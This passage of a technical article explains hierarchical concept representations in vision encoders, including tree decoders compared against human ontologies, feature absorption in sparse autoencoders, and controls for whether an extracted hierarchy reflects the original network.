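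Schwalbe and colleagues therefore let the decoder stop early. If the best child's similarity to the photograph is below a threshold estimated from the training images, the decoder returns the parent. For example, it might answer "vehicle" when a photograph of a coach fits neither "motor vehicle" nor "boat". On the three larger datasets, stopping early brought the answers closer to the point where the full search would have first chosen a wrong child. It did not bring them significantly closer to the correct class in SUMO, a general ontology written by people.

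The comparison with SUMO and two other human ontologies, OpenCyc and Yago, also showed that encoders that classified more accurately tended to have less plausible trees. Trees built from image vectors supported more accurate classification than trees built from text vectors, but their agreement with the ontologies was lower by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Schwalbe and colleagues also trained a small network to transform the vectors to match a chosen tree. In a test on CIFAR-10, the network had to swap two leaves, such as "automobile" and "frog". For one CLIP model, this lowered accuracy by 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on whether the classifier compared photographs with class averages or with text. The test is severe because it forces two classes into the wrong positions, but the drop in accuracy shows that changing the hierarchy in the vectors can damage information they already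 encode.

### Sparse autoencoders and absorption

A sparse autoencoder extracts concepts without labels. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each activation h as a weighted sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises or limits the number of active features. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to name it.

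This pressure to use few features conflicts with the hierarchy rule. Suppose dogs lie at (1, 1), all other animals at (1, 0) and chairs at (0, 0). An autoencoder could learn the features (1, 0) for "animal" and (0, 1) for what distinguishes dogs, but it would then need two active features for each dog. If it learns (1, 0) and (1, 1) instead, it reconstructs everything just as well with one active feature per dog. Training therefore favours this second solution, even though the "animal" feature then stays off for dogs.

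This is absorption, in which a general feature stops firing where a more specific one fires. The parent appears absent, although a linear probe with a threshold of 0.5 on the first coordinate still detects every animal, including the dogs. So a missing feature in a sparse autoencoder is poor evidence that the network lacks the concept.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified the problem in autoencoders for the language model Gemma. Their parent concepts were first letters, such as "starts with L". They distinguished absorption from feature splitting, where several features share a general concept. To detect splitting, they trained probes that could use only k features. For the letter L, accuracy rose sharply when the probe could use two features instead of one, while for N it hardly changed. Absorption was more common in autoencoders with larger dictionaries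 and fewer active features, as one would expect if sparsity causes it.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for a good hierarchy of features. They illustrate them with "tennis" as the parent and "tennis racket" and "tennis serve" as children:

| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand the concept behind each feature |
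| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis" |
| Sibling similarity | The children of "tennis" have something in common |
| Activation implication | When "tennis racket" is active, so is "tennis" |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, "tennis" is usually at least as strong |
| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" is active, at least one child often is too |
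| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" tends to be stronger when its active children are stronger |

Activation implication applies the hierarchy rule to yes/no predictions, and activation dominance applies a weaker form of it to scores. The relation between parent and child concepts is looser than "is a kind of", since "racket" can be a child of "tennis" even though a racket is not a kind of tennis.

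The researchers compared six types of autoencoder on image vectors from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4. Most types do not produce a hierarchy directly, so they linked two features if one was usually active whenever the other was. This rule guarantees a fairly high score for activation implication, but it also hides the worst cases of absorption, because a parent that is never active with its child is not linked to it.

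Even a standard autoencoder learned features that formed sensible groups of parents and children. On CLIP, about a third of its features belonged to the hierarchy, children were mostly more specific than their parents, and siblings resembled each other. But parents often activated without any of their children, and the activation strengths of parents and children did not match well. Grandien and colleagues call this mismatch soft absorption. In the example above, a dog feature at (0.5, 1) would cause it, because a dog would activate "animal" at only 0.5 and "dog" at 1, while every other animal would activate "animal" at 1.

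Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The exception came from an autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations under several nested limits on the number of active features. About a third of its 3,341 linked features were at the third level or deeper, and its parents and children fired together more often, but soft absorption persisted. The results were similar for all three encoders, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the difficulties to the autoencoders' training rather than their input vectors.

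H-SAE, an autoencoder with a fixed hierarchy, puts 16 children under each parent and makes them fire together consistently. But its features scored close to random on the interpretability measure, and the children were almost never more specific than their parents, so the hierarchy had little meaning.

Features that fire together can also share something other than a category. One learned hierarchy placed swimming pools and billiards under a common feature for "pool". Grandien and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, which use the same word for both. Another grouped angels with birds, probably because both have wings.

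### Evidence about the original network

Critics can object that building a hierarchy into a model or decoder doesn't show that the original network represents it. A decoder that identifies the leaf and looks up its ancestors will be perfectly consistent with any tree, including one that puts dogs and penguins under the same parent. The H-SAE results support this objection, because the method produced orderly relations between features without a meaningful hierarchy.

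Many of these methods leave the encoder frozen, and the usual argument is that whatever they read must therefore have been in its activations already. This supports the claim that the method added no information about the photograph more strongly than the claim that the encoder contains the hierarchy, because the relations between concepts may come from the taxonomy, the search procedure or the labels that trained the decoder. Deep-HiCEM, for example, reads frozen CLIP vectors but trains new layers to arrange the concepts it finds in a tree.

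The hyperbolic model's encoder is frozen, but HyCoCLIP's own training had already imposed the cones, so the results are evidence about HyCoCLIP and not about vision models in general. On SUN397 with 50 concepts, the same method reached 69.9% accuracy with HyCoCLIP vectors and 51.7% with ordinary CLIP vectors. The lower accuracy doesn't show that CLIP lacks a hierarchy. CLIP scales all its vectors to the same length, so every concept gets an equally wide cone and the method cannot tell broad concepts from narrow ones.

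Tree extraction is more likely to describe the original encoder, because no human taxonomy determines which classes it merges. But repeated merging produces a tree from any set of vectors, even random ones. The low accuracy of the ImageNet trees also suggests that they summarize poorly how the encoder separates a thousand classes.

A shuffled hierarchy would be a useful control for the search down the tree. The researcher would keep the photographs, leaf vectors and shape of the tree, but assign the leaves to random positions and recompute the parents as averages. If the search recovered paths through the shuffled tree just as well, its success would come from the leaves and the search procedure. If it did clearly worse, that would be evidence that the encoder places related concepts together.
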